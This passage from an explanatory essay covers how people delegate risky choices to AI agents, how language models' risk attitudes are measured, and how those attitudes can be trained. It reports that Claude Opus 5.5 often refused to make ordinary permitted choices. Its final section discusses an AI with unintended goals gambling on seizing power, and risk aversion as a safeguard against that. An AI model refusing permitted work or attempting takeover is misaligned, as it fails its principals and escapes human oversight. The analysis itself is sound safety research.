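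Limiting how bold an agent can be isn't enough either. A self-driving car that copied a passenger's extreme caution about being late might go 30 mph over the speed limit to make sure it arrives on time. A "cautious" setting therefore has to specify which outcomes the agent guards against.

Developers cannot escape responsibility by asking for approval at the last moment, either. When one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged only the test driver, although the car had alerted her 0.2 seconds before the impact. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that a user's approval counts as real endorsement only if the user has enough information about the agent's plan and enough time to consider it.

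## Ellis and Huang's experiment: instructing an agent or showing it choices

An agent needs to predict what its principal would approve, because asking her at every step would defeat the purpose of delegating. It can learn from what she tells it or from what she has chosen before. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two in an experiment with real payments.

### The design

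American adults recruited online made 13 choices, each between two lotteries. Each participant then had at least a minute to write instructions for an AI agent that would later choose for them, and could look back at their choices while writing. They also decided whether another agent should receive their choices or their instructions, and then made 13 new, similar choices. Ellis and Huang excluded 23 people who had pasted text into their instructions and six whose instructions were useless, such as "select A", which left 267 participants.

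For each subject, Ellis and Huang ran two agents on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. One agent received her first 13 choices and the other received only her instructions. Each agent then predicted her 13 new choices, and its match rate is the share it got right.

The computer picked one of four sets of answers to the new problems and paid out one lottery from it, so every step could affect the subject's payment. One set was the subject's own, the two agents produced one each, and the fourth came from the agent she had picked. Subjects did not know while making the new choices that these would serve as the test, so they had no reason to try to be predictable.

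Two of the 13 questions in each part were easy, for example because one lottery dominated the other, and five were hard. The other six tested for both forms of Allais's paradox. They came in two groups of three, built from a smaller prize M, a larger prize H and two numbers p and r:

1. M for certain, or H with probability p
2. M for certain, or H with probability pr and M with probability 1 − r
3. M with probability r, or H with probability pr

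An expected-utility chooser takes the safer option in all three questions or in none, unless she is indifferent. Switching between the first and third questions is a common-ratio pattern, and switching between the second and third is a common-consequence pattern. With p = 4/5 and r = 1/4, the first and third questions have the same odds as Kahneman and Tversky's problem. In the second part, one group used p = 10/11 and r = 11/100. These are Allais's odds, except that Ellis and Huang replaced the certain prize with a 95% chance of it.

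### How well the agents predicted

| What the prediction used | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the subject | 65% |
| Two of her easy choices | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| An EU model fitted to her 13 choices | 75% |

Agents shown a person's past choices did better than agents given instructions by about three percentage points. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13. Showing an agent two choices worked as well as giving it instructions, if the choices came from the hard or Allais-type questions. Almost everyone answers the easy questions the same way, so those answers reveal little about any one person.

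Much of the match rate does not depend on the individual, since an agent given no information about a subject was still right 65% of the time. Giving the agent her instructions added about six points, and showing it her choices added about nine. The agent shown her choices was right on 99% of the easy questions but only 70% of the Allais-type questions and 69% of the hard ones, where guessing would score 50%.

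Subjects' instructions seem to have done worse than their choices because subjects found instructions hard to write. When Claude wrote instructions from a subject's choices, an agent that read only those instructions did about as well as one that saw the choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for the subjects' own, and used the words "expected" and "value" far more often. Length alone doesn't explain the success of Claude's instructions, because they also summarised the choices that had proved informative.

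The results were similar when Ellis and Huang replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The main exception was that instructions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than the subjects' own, though GPT-5.4 reached 74% when given Claude's instructions.

### Subjects with more Allais-type choices

Each subject could show up to four Allais-type patterns in the first part, counting patterns in either direction. A quarter showed none, and 23% showed three or four. Both agents did worse for subjects who showed more of them, especially the agent with instructions. These are the match rates implied by Ellis and Huang's regression:

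| Allais-type patterns | From instructions | From choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 78% |
| Four | 61% | 68% |

Ellis and Huang suggest that people who depart from EU have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. An EU chooser needs to describe only how she values money, while someone who follows prospect theory would also have to describe how she weighs probabilities.

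Random error alone can't explain why the gap widens. Someone who answered every question by tossing a coin would show two of the four patterns on average, but no agent could predict her answers, so both agents would do equally badly. Carelessness might explain the widening gap, if the people who chose carelessly also wrote careless instructions.

The fitted EU model is evidence that the agent with past choices had not learned to reproduce the Allais pattern. The model's best guesses can't include an Allais pattern, yet it predicted as well as Claude did, and their predictions matched on 80% of the questions. A version based on cumulative prospect theory, which allows the pattern, gave similar results. Thirteen choices are probably too few to estimate a person's probability weights as well as her utilities. At least with so little data, abandoning EU does not help an assistant predict its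 principal's choices.

### What a match rate can show

If people choose inconsistently, even an agent that understood them perfectly would not match all their choices. Suppose someone picks the option she really prefers 80% of the time. An agent that knew her preferences would match 80% of her choices, so a match rate of 74% would be close to the limit. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023) reports an experiment in which the same people faced 91 pairs of lotteries twice. The majority choice changed in only four pairs, but individuals often switched. Ellis and Huang never repeated a question exactly, so we can't tell how many of their agents' errors came from misunderstanding the subject and how many from the subject's inconsistency.

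However, the errors matter to the principal whatever their cause. An agent with a match rate of 74% chooses differently from her about one time in four. That may be harmless when she hardly cares which lottery she gets, but the match rate gives those differences the same weight as serious mistakes.

A correct prediction also doesn't show that the subject endorses the choice. The payments gave subjects a reason to write instructions that would lead to the choices they wanted, which might differ from the choices they would make themselves. Someone who regretted always playing safe might have told the agent to go for the higher average payment. If she then played safe again, an agent that followed her instructions would have had a low match rate. This is realistic, since most of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects wanted to follow independence and later broke it.

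Similarly, an agent that correctly predicted A and D would score well even if the subject would correct those choices, as Savage did. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when her statements and choices differ, and they leave such cases to future research.

The two Claude agents disagreed on 25% of the questions, or about three out of 13. Each question had two options, so one of the agents was right whenever they disagreed. The overall match rates imply that the agent with past choices was right in about 57% of these cases. When Ellis and Huang gave a Claude agent both kinds of information, it followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts, while a GPT-5.4 agent did so in 49% of its own conflicts. They attribute the difference to how the two companies train their models, but the models differ in many other ways.

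Following the principal's instructions may lower the match rate, but it is not obviously wrong, because instructions are requests, while her past choices are only evidence of her preferences. A practical solution would be to show her the few cases where her instructions and past choices conflict and ask what she wants.

Subjects were not good at judging which agent understood them better. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than chance. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but they greatly overestimated the difference between the two. But with only about three disagreements per subject, a single unusual choice could decide which agent counted as better, so some of the apparent misjudgements were probably bad luck.

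### Price lists, self-reports and past behaviour

Economists often measure risk aversion with a price list. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a well-known example by Charles Holt and Susan Laury. Each of its ten rows offers a choice between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is 10% in the first row and rises by ten percentage points per row. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier lottery in the fifth row, and a cautious person switches later.

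The switching point measures how cautious someone is but not why. A person who values every dollar equally and has r(p) = p² switches in the seventh row, and so does an EU chooser whose utility is the square root of her winnings. With suitable prizes, the first person would make Allais's choices, but the EU chooser never would.

A travel assistant could use the same method for journey times. In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, one itinerary has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16, while another has a 40% chance of taking 8 and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a traveller who prefers the first either dislikes the risk itself or finds the last hours of a long journey especially unpleasant.

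Long lists are tiring, and the answers are not very stable. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from more than 579,000 people. They estimated reliability, the share of the differences between people that isn't random error:

| Type of measure | Example | Reliability |
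|---|---|---|
| Self-reported willingness to take risks | "Are you willing to take risks?" | 0.61 |
| Self-reported frequency of risky behaviour | Drinks in the past week | 0.60 |
| Behavioural tasks | Choices between lotteries | 0.25 |

Reliability varied widely around the averages. It was 0.91 for reports of how often people smoke and 0.18 for reports of unethical behaviour. Tasks about investment (0.33) were somewhat more reliable than tasks about insurance (0.21).

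The measures also differ in which people they identify as cautious. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, and between measures of different types it was about 0.1 or less. A correlation of 0.1 means that one measure accounts for 1% of the variation in the other. The measures' reliability explained very little of how strongly they correlated, so they may be measuring different things.

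Self-reports look better than lottery choices in these findings and worse in Ellis and Huang's, but the two sets of findings measure different things. Ellis and Huang used lottery choices to predict more lottery choices within the same half-hour, whereas Bagaïni and colleagues examined how stable people's answers were over months and years. A simple rating scale is also easier to answer than a request for written instructions. Past choices may therefore be the better guide when an agent will soon face more decisions of the same kind, and self-reports when it needs a rough idea of someone's general attitude.

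Even methods that all use money give different estimates of the same person's risk aversion. Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, tested 198 students with four common methods. In one, students collected boxes worth €0.50 each, knowing that one box in a hundred hid a bomb that would wipe out their earnings. When two methods were compared for the same student, they agreed less than half the time, about as often as if the student had chosen at random. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, found similar inconsistency across six methods tested on 1,507 people.

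But the students seemed to know how much risk they were taking. When Holzmeister and Stefan asked them how risky each decision was, their answers tracked the risks they had taken. The researchers conclude that people may want different amounts of risk in different tasks, so the variation isn't necessarily error. If so, averaging the results across tasks would give an assistant a risk attitude that its principal doesn't hold in any of them.

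Stable but noisy preferences would also produce some disagreement between methods. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) examined why people often seem more cautious when they choose between lotteries than when they value them. Even under their strictest assumptions about noise, 80–90% of the experiments were compatible with stable preferences. But a more demanding test, which linked each person's choices to her own valuations, rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The differences had no consistent direction overall. People were more cautious in choices than in valuations when comparing a sure sum with a two-outcome lottery, but more cautious in valuations when the lottery had three outcomes, as Allais's B does. An assistant therefore can't correct for the method by adding a fixed amount of caution.

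Watching someone's real-life choices avoids artificial questions but gives incomplete information. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that an assistant with access to a trading app can see which shares a user bought and what the others cost, but not which alternatives she considered. She may have bought a safe fund because she is cautious or because it was the first one on the list. They suggest asking her afterwards how satisfied she was with a trade.

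### When honesty pays

So far we have assumed that people try to describe themselves accurately. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, asks when they have a reason to. An agent turns each report from its principal into some action, so by choosing what to report she can steer it to any action within a certain range. The most she can gain by misreporting is

U(best action she can steer it to) − U(action it takes after an honest report)

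where U is her own evaluation of the result. Honesty is optimal exactly when this difference is zero, which means that the agent already does the best it can for her within that range.

Suppose, for example, that an agent in an auction bids whatever its principal says an item is worth to her. The item is worth $200 to her, and the only rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $300. If the winner pays her own bid, the principal makes nothing by reporting honestly, because she pays $200 for something worth $200. If she reports $100 instead, she wins a third of the time and makes $100 when she does, an average of about $33. If the winner pays the rival's bid, she can't do better than reporting honestly.

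Dube measures results by expected utility, but the comparison also works for an REU chooser who evaluates the decision once. Suppose an assistant uses the 0-to-10 question from the Rethink Priorities proposal and books the safe restaurant, B, only for users who answer 3 or less. If Kate's honest answer is 4, the assistant tries for Restaurant A, but she prefers the table at B and can get it by answering 3.

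When a developer limits how far a tool adapts to its user, the user has a reason to exaggerate if an honest answer no longer gets her what she wants but another answer would. Dube found this incentive in a simulated auction with 25 language models after limiting their bids. Exaggerated answers would also mislead a developer who used them to study users' attitudes. A tool that fully adopts its user's attitude gives her no reason to exaggerate, though she may still describe herself badly. Even with money at stake, Ellis and Huang's subjects wrote instructions that were less informative than their choices.

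### Expecting the agent to choose as people do

Users also need to know how an agent will behave if they tell it nothing. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked 300 Americans to make nine economic decisions and then predict the average choice of an AI system acting for an unspecified user. The system was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now an old model. In two of the decisions, people chose how many tokens to bet:

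| Bet | People's average | Predicted for the AI | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens, 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Up to 200 tokens, 50% chance of 2.5 times the bet | 92 | 97 | 123 |

GPT-4o was much more cautious than people on the first bet and bolder on the second, but the predictions stayed close to the human average both times. On the first bet, the predictions were further from GPT-4o's choice than people's own bets were.

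People also expected the AI to resemble them personally. Someone who bet ten tokens more than average predicted that the AI would bet about four more. People projected their own choices onto other people to a similar degree, and those with more experience of AI were not clearly less prone to projection. Because this second tendency doesn't depend on what the AI does, He and colleagues expect it to outlast GPT-4o.

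In their theoretical model, both mistakes lead people to delegate too much. Improving the AI can even make people worse off, if it persuades them to hand over decisions they would still make better themselves. The mistakes could also affect what people tell an agent. If Kate assumes that her assistant is as cautious as she is, she may not think to tell it how cautious she is.

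## Measuring and changing the risk attitudes of language models

If Kate doesn't mention her caution, her assistant defaults to its model's attitude to risk. Researchers measured these attitudes in dozens of models in 2026. The newer models in their studies mostly choose the option with the highest average payoff, which for Kate would mean trying for Restaurant A.

### A benchmark of even-chance gambles

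*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from Rethink Priorities, is the widest survey and estimates each model's certainty equivalent. In the basic task, a model chooses between a sure number of game tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The researchers vary the sure amount from 5 to 15, present each choice 50 times, and fit a curve to how often the model takes the sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount at which the curve crosses 50%. Because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens, a risk-neutral model that takes the sure amount when the options tie at 10 gets a certainty equivalent of about 9.5.

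The certainty equivalent of OpenAI's full-size model rose steadily towards that figure, from 7.57 tokens in GPT-4.1 to 9.29 in GPT-5.1 and 9.49 in GPT-5.6. The smaller versions changed less steadily, and one became more cautious for several generations, but by GPT-5.6 all of them were within half a token of risk neutrality.

The researchers also told nine models from different companies whom they were choosing for. When the tokens belonged to a person, the model had to estimate what that person would prefer. These are six of the nine:

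| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models distinguished between beneficiaries, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for any other beneficiary. If these models treated the value of Kate's dinners the way they treated tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol would try for Restaurant A, Kimi K3 would book Restaurant B, and Opus 5 would be almost exactly indifferent. The choice of model could therefore determine where someone eats if they give no instructions.

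### The exceptions: Claude Opus 5 and 5.5

Mikaelson and colleagues also placed even-chance gambles in thirteen realistic stories. Most models stayed close to neutral, but Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the stories. In one, the model manages a teachers' pension fund and compares a sure annual return with an even chance of 12% or 2%. Opus 5 preferred a sure 6% to the gamble, which averages 7%. Its stated reason was that a shortfall would hurt pensioners more than a surplus would help them. That is diminishing marginal utility, which EU allows, so the choice isn't evidence of pure risk aversion. The researchers acknowledge that they did not try to separate the two explanations, and that a model's stated reason may not be the real one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly cautious in this story, but in none of the others.

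In another story, the options are how many decisions the model may make without human review. Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 unreviewed decisions in every 100 over an even chance of 80 or 10. It wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same gamble over a guaranteed 34, because the gamble averages 45.

Opus 5 was also the least stable of the four models that the researchers examined most closely for stability. Across repeated runs of the same question, its certainty equivalent had a spread of 0.31 tokens, while no other model exceeded 0.04. Showing it all the sure amounts at once instead of one at a time moved its certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens, and swapping the order of the two options moved it by 0.95. The same changes had no effect on the other three. (The paper's text describes Opus 5 as more stable than the rest,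 but the figures measure spread, so a higher number means less stability.)

Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, often refused to choose. It refused every time when the tokens were its own, and 69% of the time when they belonged to a person and had no stated use. Opus 5 had never refused in 17,750 calls. Mikaelson and colleagues describe the refusals as extreme risk aversion, but the model was probably reacting to the wording. In the story about human review, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first, and caution about risk shouldn't depend on the order. A refusal isn't necessarily cautious for the principal either, because an assistant that declines to choose a pension fund leaves the savings wherever they already are.

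### Caution that grows with the stakes

The researchers then offered gambles over dollars, with average payoffs from $10 to $10 million. Each gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average. The table shows roughly how much of the average each model would give up for certainty:

| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
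| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |

Two smaller models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B, stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every level. GPT-5.6 Sol looked perfectly risk-neutral when it played for tokens, but it gave up about $800,000 on average to avoid the largest gamble.

A rank-dependent chooser who valued every dollar equally would give up the same percentage at every level, so the growth must come from something else, such as the diminishing value of money. But diminishing value can't explain the caution of Opus 5 and Gemini at $10. An EU chooser whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth would give up 5% of a gamble that small only if she owned about $15 besides. The models may have learned from human writing that large sums call for care, or their later training may have made them cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues leave the cause open. In either case, someone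 who tested an assistant with $1,000 could not assume that it would treat her retirement savings the same way.

### Why newer models are closer to neutral

Older models rarely departed from the highest average payoff because of arithmetic mistakes. The researchers had two other AI models classify 13,538 explanations of such departures. Most of the older models had worked out the averages but then based their choices on the story instead. Newer models more often ignored the story altogether in their explanations. Among choices that did follow the highest average, the share of explanations that ignored the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

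This makes newer models more predictable, but not necessarily better at serving the principal. A model that ignores whether the stakes are tokens or teachers' pensions may also ignore details that affect how much risk a particular person can bear. The benchmark doesn't test this directly, since nobody in the stories gives instructions about risk.

### What even chances cannot show

Every gamble in the benchmark has two equally likely outcomes, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, so the benchmark cannot detect the Allais pattern. As with a price list, the result shows how cautious a model is but not why. When choosing for a person, Opus 5 had a certainty equivalent of 7.98 tokens. This fits a rank-dependent rule that gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.40, but it also fits EU with a utility of roughly x^0.75, where x is the number of tokens.

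A neutral result is just as uninformative about this. A weighting function can equal 0.5 at a probability of 0.5 and still give the step from 99% to certainty far more weight than the step from 10% to 11%. A model with such a function would look risk-neutral on the benchmark but could still choose A and D.

A better test would ask the model itself the three linked questions from Ellis and Huang's experiment, without giving it information about any user. Repeating each question many times, which is easy with software, would distinguish a real Allais pattern from noise.

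### Preferences in a model's internal scores

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a way to measure a preference with little or no sampling. They make a model answer with a single letter, A or B. Before it produces the letter, a language model gives every possible next piece of text a numerical score, and the scores determine the probabilities. At the standard setting,

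log(probability of A / probability of B) = score of A − score of B

Economists use this same formula to estimate preferences from noisy human choices, but they have to infer the scores from many choices. Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly from seven open models. For five closed models, they relied mainly on repeated answers.

The options were investment portfolios with a stated average return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent. Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

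V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where a positive β means risk aversion. All twelve models had a positive β, but the values differed by a factor of almost four. The difference affects choices. Suppose that one portfolio returns 10% on average with a standard deviation of 30%, and another returns 5% with a standard deviation of 10%. A model should favour the riskier one if its β is below about 0.0057.

| Model | β | Favours | Consistency when a worse option is added |
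|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.004 | Riskier | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | Riskier | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | Riskier | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | Safer | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.009 | Safer | 0.92 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 | Safer | 0.82 |

The last column comes from a test in which Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the others. Nobody should want it, so it shouldn't affect the choice between the first two. A score of 1 means it had no effect. A score of 0.12 means the odds between the original two changed by a factor of about 15, enough to turn an even split into 94% against 6%.

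The models' answers also depended on position. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one letter, and several almost always gave the same one. This bias makes no difference when the portfolios are identical, but it could determine the choice when they are nearly equally good. Buchanan and Foster corrected for it by presenting each pair in both orders, which an assistant that queries its model only once does not do.

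The models did better on the basic tests. They always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one with a lower return and higher risk, and they rarely preferred one portfolio to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

These results seem to conflict with the near-neutrality that Mikaelson and colleagues found, probably in part because Buchanan and Foster tested mostly older models and gave them no chance to reason before answering. In the benchmark, the early OpenAI models were also more cautious when they had to answer immediately. The subject matter may also contribute, since investment was the only story in which even the most neutral models became cautious.

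The fitted function is the expected value of x − βx², where x is the return. This makes it an EU rule with a quadratic utility, so no value of β can produce the Allais pattern. For Ministral, that utility peaks at a return of about 44% and falls at higher returns. The function may summarise the model's choices among these portfolios, but it is unsuitable for choosing among investments with a small chance of a very large gain.

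### Studies that vary the probabilities

Two other papers from 2026 come closer to testing the rules in this debate. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) varied the chance of winning and estimated a weighting function, mainly for Qwen3-4B, a small model that can reason at length before it answers. With reasoning switched on, the model's weighting function and its utility for money were both close to straight lines, and it showed little loss aversion. It took almost every gamble that paid more on average than the sure amount and refused almost every one that paid less, without being instructed to do so.

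It still departed from EU in other ways. It strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, and it named lower prices for selling an object than for buying it, the opposite of what people usually do.

Tak and colleagues also tested the independence axiom, and models that reasoned did better on the axiom tests overall. However, the independence test can't show whether a model shares the Allais pattern. They told the model to make as much money as possible, and their example compares a 67% chance of $30 with a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option dominates the second, so a chooser following REU or CPT would pick it too.

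Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about progress. They asked twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 classic psychology questions, and found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences. For example, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro switched from caution to risk-taking every time the researchers described the same final amounts as losses instead of gains. This switch is the effect of a reference point, which CPT includes and REU does not.

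But the models' answers were not human-like on probability weighting. In the relevant problem from Kahneman and Tversky, most people prefer a 0.1% chance of $5,000 to a sure $5, and would also rather lose $5 for certain than face a 0.1% chance of losing $5,000. None of the four largest models gave that pair of answers in a hundred attempts. In 92% of attempts, GPT-4 gave the answers that Bini and colleagues classify as rational, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave a combination that was neither rational nor typical of people.

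In both papers, the models tested avoided unknown odds and did not weight probabilities as people do. The results differ on framing and loss aversion, where some of the older models resembled people and the reasoning model mostly didn't. The age of the models is a likely reason, because those in the second paper answered without extended reasoning. The claim that more advanced models have more human-like preferences no longer fits the trend in the November benchmark.

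None of this shows that language models satisfy independence. Bini and colleagues' sixteen questions do not include Allais's, and Buchanan and Foster give each portfolio's average and spread but not the probabilities of different results. The evidence does suggest that an assistant built on a recent reasoning model won't copy a principal's probability weighting unless someone changes how it chooses.

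### Changing the attitude with prompts

The easiest way to try to change a model's risk attitudes is to give it a role description. Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who follow EU. This reduced the share of human-like answers to preference questions by only about 3 or 4 percentage points. Adding a step-by-step procedure for applying EU, or a summary of known human biases, did not help and sometimes made the answers worse.

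Emotional instructions had a much larger effect on reasoning models. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act as if it were afraid, it refused nearly every gamble, whatever the payoff. Weakening the wording did not reliably weaken the effect. They also tried adding a pattern associated with fear to the model's internal activity while it worked. The stronger the pattern, the more cautious the model became, but it still took better gambles more often than worse ones. Adjusting the pattern's strength could therefore give rough control over caution, although this method's effects were less reliable.

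Under the fearful instructions, the fitted weighting function became strongly convex, the shape that makes a rank-dependent chooser pessimistic. But the model refused almost every gamble, and many different rules fit that behavior, so the result does not show that the prompt made the model follow a pessimistic rank-dependent rule. An assistant that refuses every gamble is also no use to a principal who is merely cautious.

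Character training is a more lasting approach. Developers describe the traits they want in a model and train it on conversations that display them, so the model keeps those traits without being reminded in each prompt. Caution with other people's money could be one such trait. The description covers situations that no list of lotteries would include, but it doesn't specify how cautious to be. Two models trained to be "careful with savings" might have quite different certainty equivalents for the same lottery, so a developer would still have to measure them.

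### Training towards a preset level of caution

Buchanan and Foster set the amount directly. They chose a target β and used it to calculate how strongly a model should favour one portfolio over another. They then adjusted the weights of Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, to bring its score differences closer to

κ[(μ_A − μ_B) − β(R_A − R_B)]

where R is μ² + σ² for each portfolio and κ controls how decisively the model chooses. They trained one version to be almost risk-neutral and another to be moderately cautious, which took about two and a half hours and just under an hour.

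| | Target β | Measured β | Chance of choosing the riskier portfolio in the example above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 0.009 | 47% |
| Nearly neutral version | 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 99% |
| Moderately cautious version | 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 67% |

The last column, derived from the fitted formulas, shows that the original model had barely any preference between these two portfolios, even though its β was fairly high. Training made its preferences much firmer and changed its attitude to risk.

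The measured values miss their targets by about 4 and 3.5 of Buchanan and Foster's own standard errors, so neither target lies within the 95% confidence interval, though Buchanan and Foster write that both do. The misses hardly matter in practice, because they change the score of even the riskiest portfolio in the test by no more than about 0.2 percentage points of return.

Training on the target attitude alone made the model much more sensitive to an irrelevant third option. Its consistency score fell from 0.92 to 0.59 in the cautious version and 0.36 in the neutral one. A developer who checked only the target attitude would have missed this problem. After Buchanan and Foster added penalties for this sensitivity and for favouring one position, the scores recovered to 0.80 and 0.95, and the trained models split almost evenly between identical portfolios.

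Both targets were less cautious than the original model, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can make a model more cautious. Both were also EU rules, but the training procedure needs only a number for each option, and REU also assigns one. A developer could write out each lottery's outcomes and probabilities, score it with a principal's risk function, and train the model to match those scores. This would probably work for simple lotteries. Finding out the principal's risk function would be harder, given how little thirteen choices revealed in Ellis and Huang's experiment.

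### One model with an adjustable CVaR level

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a single model whose caution can be set each time it runs, which avoids the expense of training a separate model for every user. The paper measures caution by CVaR, the average result in the worst cases, and the user chooses what fraction of cases counts as the worst.

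Liu and colleagues modify a common form of training in which a model learns to produce replies that get a high average score from a second model. At each step, they instead draw a fraction at random, sample several replies to the same prompt, and train the model to improve the worst ones, with the fraction setting how many count as worst. A small additional network estimates the score that separates the worst replies from the rest. Another network blends several sets of adjustments to the model's weights according to the chosen fraction. This gave more reliable control than stating the fraction in the prompt.

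In tests of the method on three models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, one adjustable model performed about as well as separate models trained for each level. There is also a proof that, under certain assumptions, the gap between neighboring training levels limits the adjustable model's error at levels between them.

However, the dial controls a different kind of risk from the one that worries Kate. Suppose that one way of answering a prompt produces 19 replies that score 1 and one harmful reply that scores −9, while another always produces replies that score 0.4. The first has the higher average, at 0.5, but its worst 5% of replies score −9. Turning the dial towards caution makes the model adopt the second. The lottery is over the model's own replies, not over what happens to the user's money, so the dial doesn't make the model recommend bonds instead of shares.

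A developer could adapt the method by scoring each reply by how the user's investment turned out. The risk setting would then affect the user's risks as well, though CVaR still could not reproduce Allais's choices.

### From small stakes to large ones

Developers can't let a model practise with millions of real pensions, so they need the caution it learns from losing small sums to carry over to high stakes. But training on small bets may not determine what the model will do with large ones.

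Suppose two expected-utility choosers start with nothing. One has a utility of √x and the other has a utility of 1 − e^(−x/41), where x is the amount in dollars. Both value an even chance of $100 or nothing at $25. But the first values an even chance of $1 million or nothing at $250,000, while the second values it at about $28. A model that had learned to give the right answer at $100 could have learned either rule, or some other rule.

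Training across a range of small stakes would help, since the two choosers already disagree about $10 gambles, though it would not determine how the curve continues beyond that range. Buchanan and Foster tested their trained models on held-back pairs of portfolios, but the returns and risks all lay within the range used in training, and the portfolios had no dollar amounts attached. The models' success shows that they learned a general rule for that range, but not how they would behave outside it.

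The November benchmark is a reason for concern because the larger models' caution changed with the stakes, even though no one had trained them on these gambles. A sensible test would train a model on sums up to, for example, $1,000, then measure its certainty equivalents at every level up to many millions and compare them with the intended rule. The test would still use hypothetical choices, and a model's answers about imaginary millions, like people's, may not reliably predict what it does with a real account.

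### Risk aversion as a safeguard against the AI itself

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill want to make AI systems risk-averse for a different reason. They worry that an AI whose training accidentally gave it goals of its own might consider trying to seize power, which would bring it enormous resources if it succeeded. They propose giving AIs sharply diminishing marginal utility for resources, so that an AI with bad goals would prefer a modest, secure reward for cooperating to a gamble on taking over.

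Suppose that an AI can cooperate and have $9 million to spend on its own ends, or try to gain a trillion times as much and get nothing if it fails. If it values every dollar equally, it should try whenever its chance of success is above one in a trillion. Suppose instead that its utility is x/(1 + x), where x is its resources in millions of dollars. Cooperating then has a utility of 0.9, and no amount of resources can bring the utility to 1, so the AI should try only if its chance of success is above 90%.

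This is ordinary expected utility theory, so the AI satisfies independence and would never show the Allais pattern. Pure risk aversion of the kind Buchak defends would do much less for safety. An AI with r(p) = p² that valued every dollar equally would try to take over whenever its chance of success was above one in a million, because a large enough prize makes up for even a heavily discounted probability.

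The proposal also concerns the AI's preferences about its own resources, not its principal's attitude to risk. The same AI could invest boldly for a client who wanted that, since the gains and losses would be the client's. Developers would have to teach it to keep its own attitude to risk separate from the client's. Mikaelson and colleagues' results suggest that models can distinguish between beneficiaries, but Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were more cautious with a person's tokens than with their own. Under the proposal, a model would have to be more cautious with its own resources than with those of a person willing to take risks.

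The most serious objection is that developers who had failed to give an AI good goals might also fail to make it risk-averse. Risk aversion learned at small stakes may not carry over to large ones, and this worry is greatest here because nobody can train or test an AI on a real opportunity to take over the world. An AI might learn to be cautious with thousands of dollars and still accept almost any gamble for control of a civilisation.

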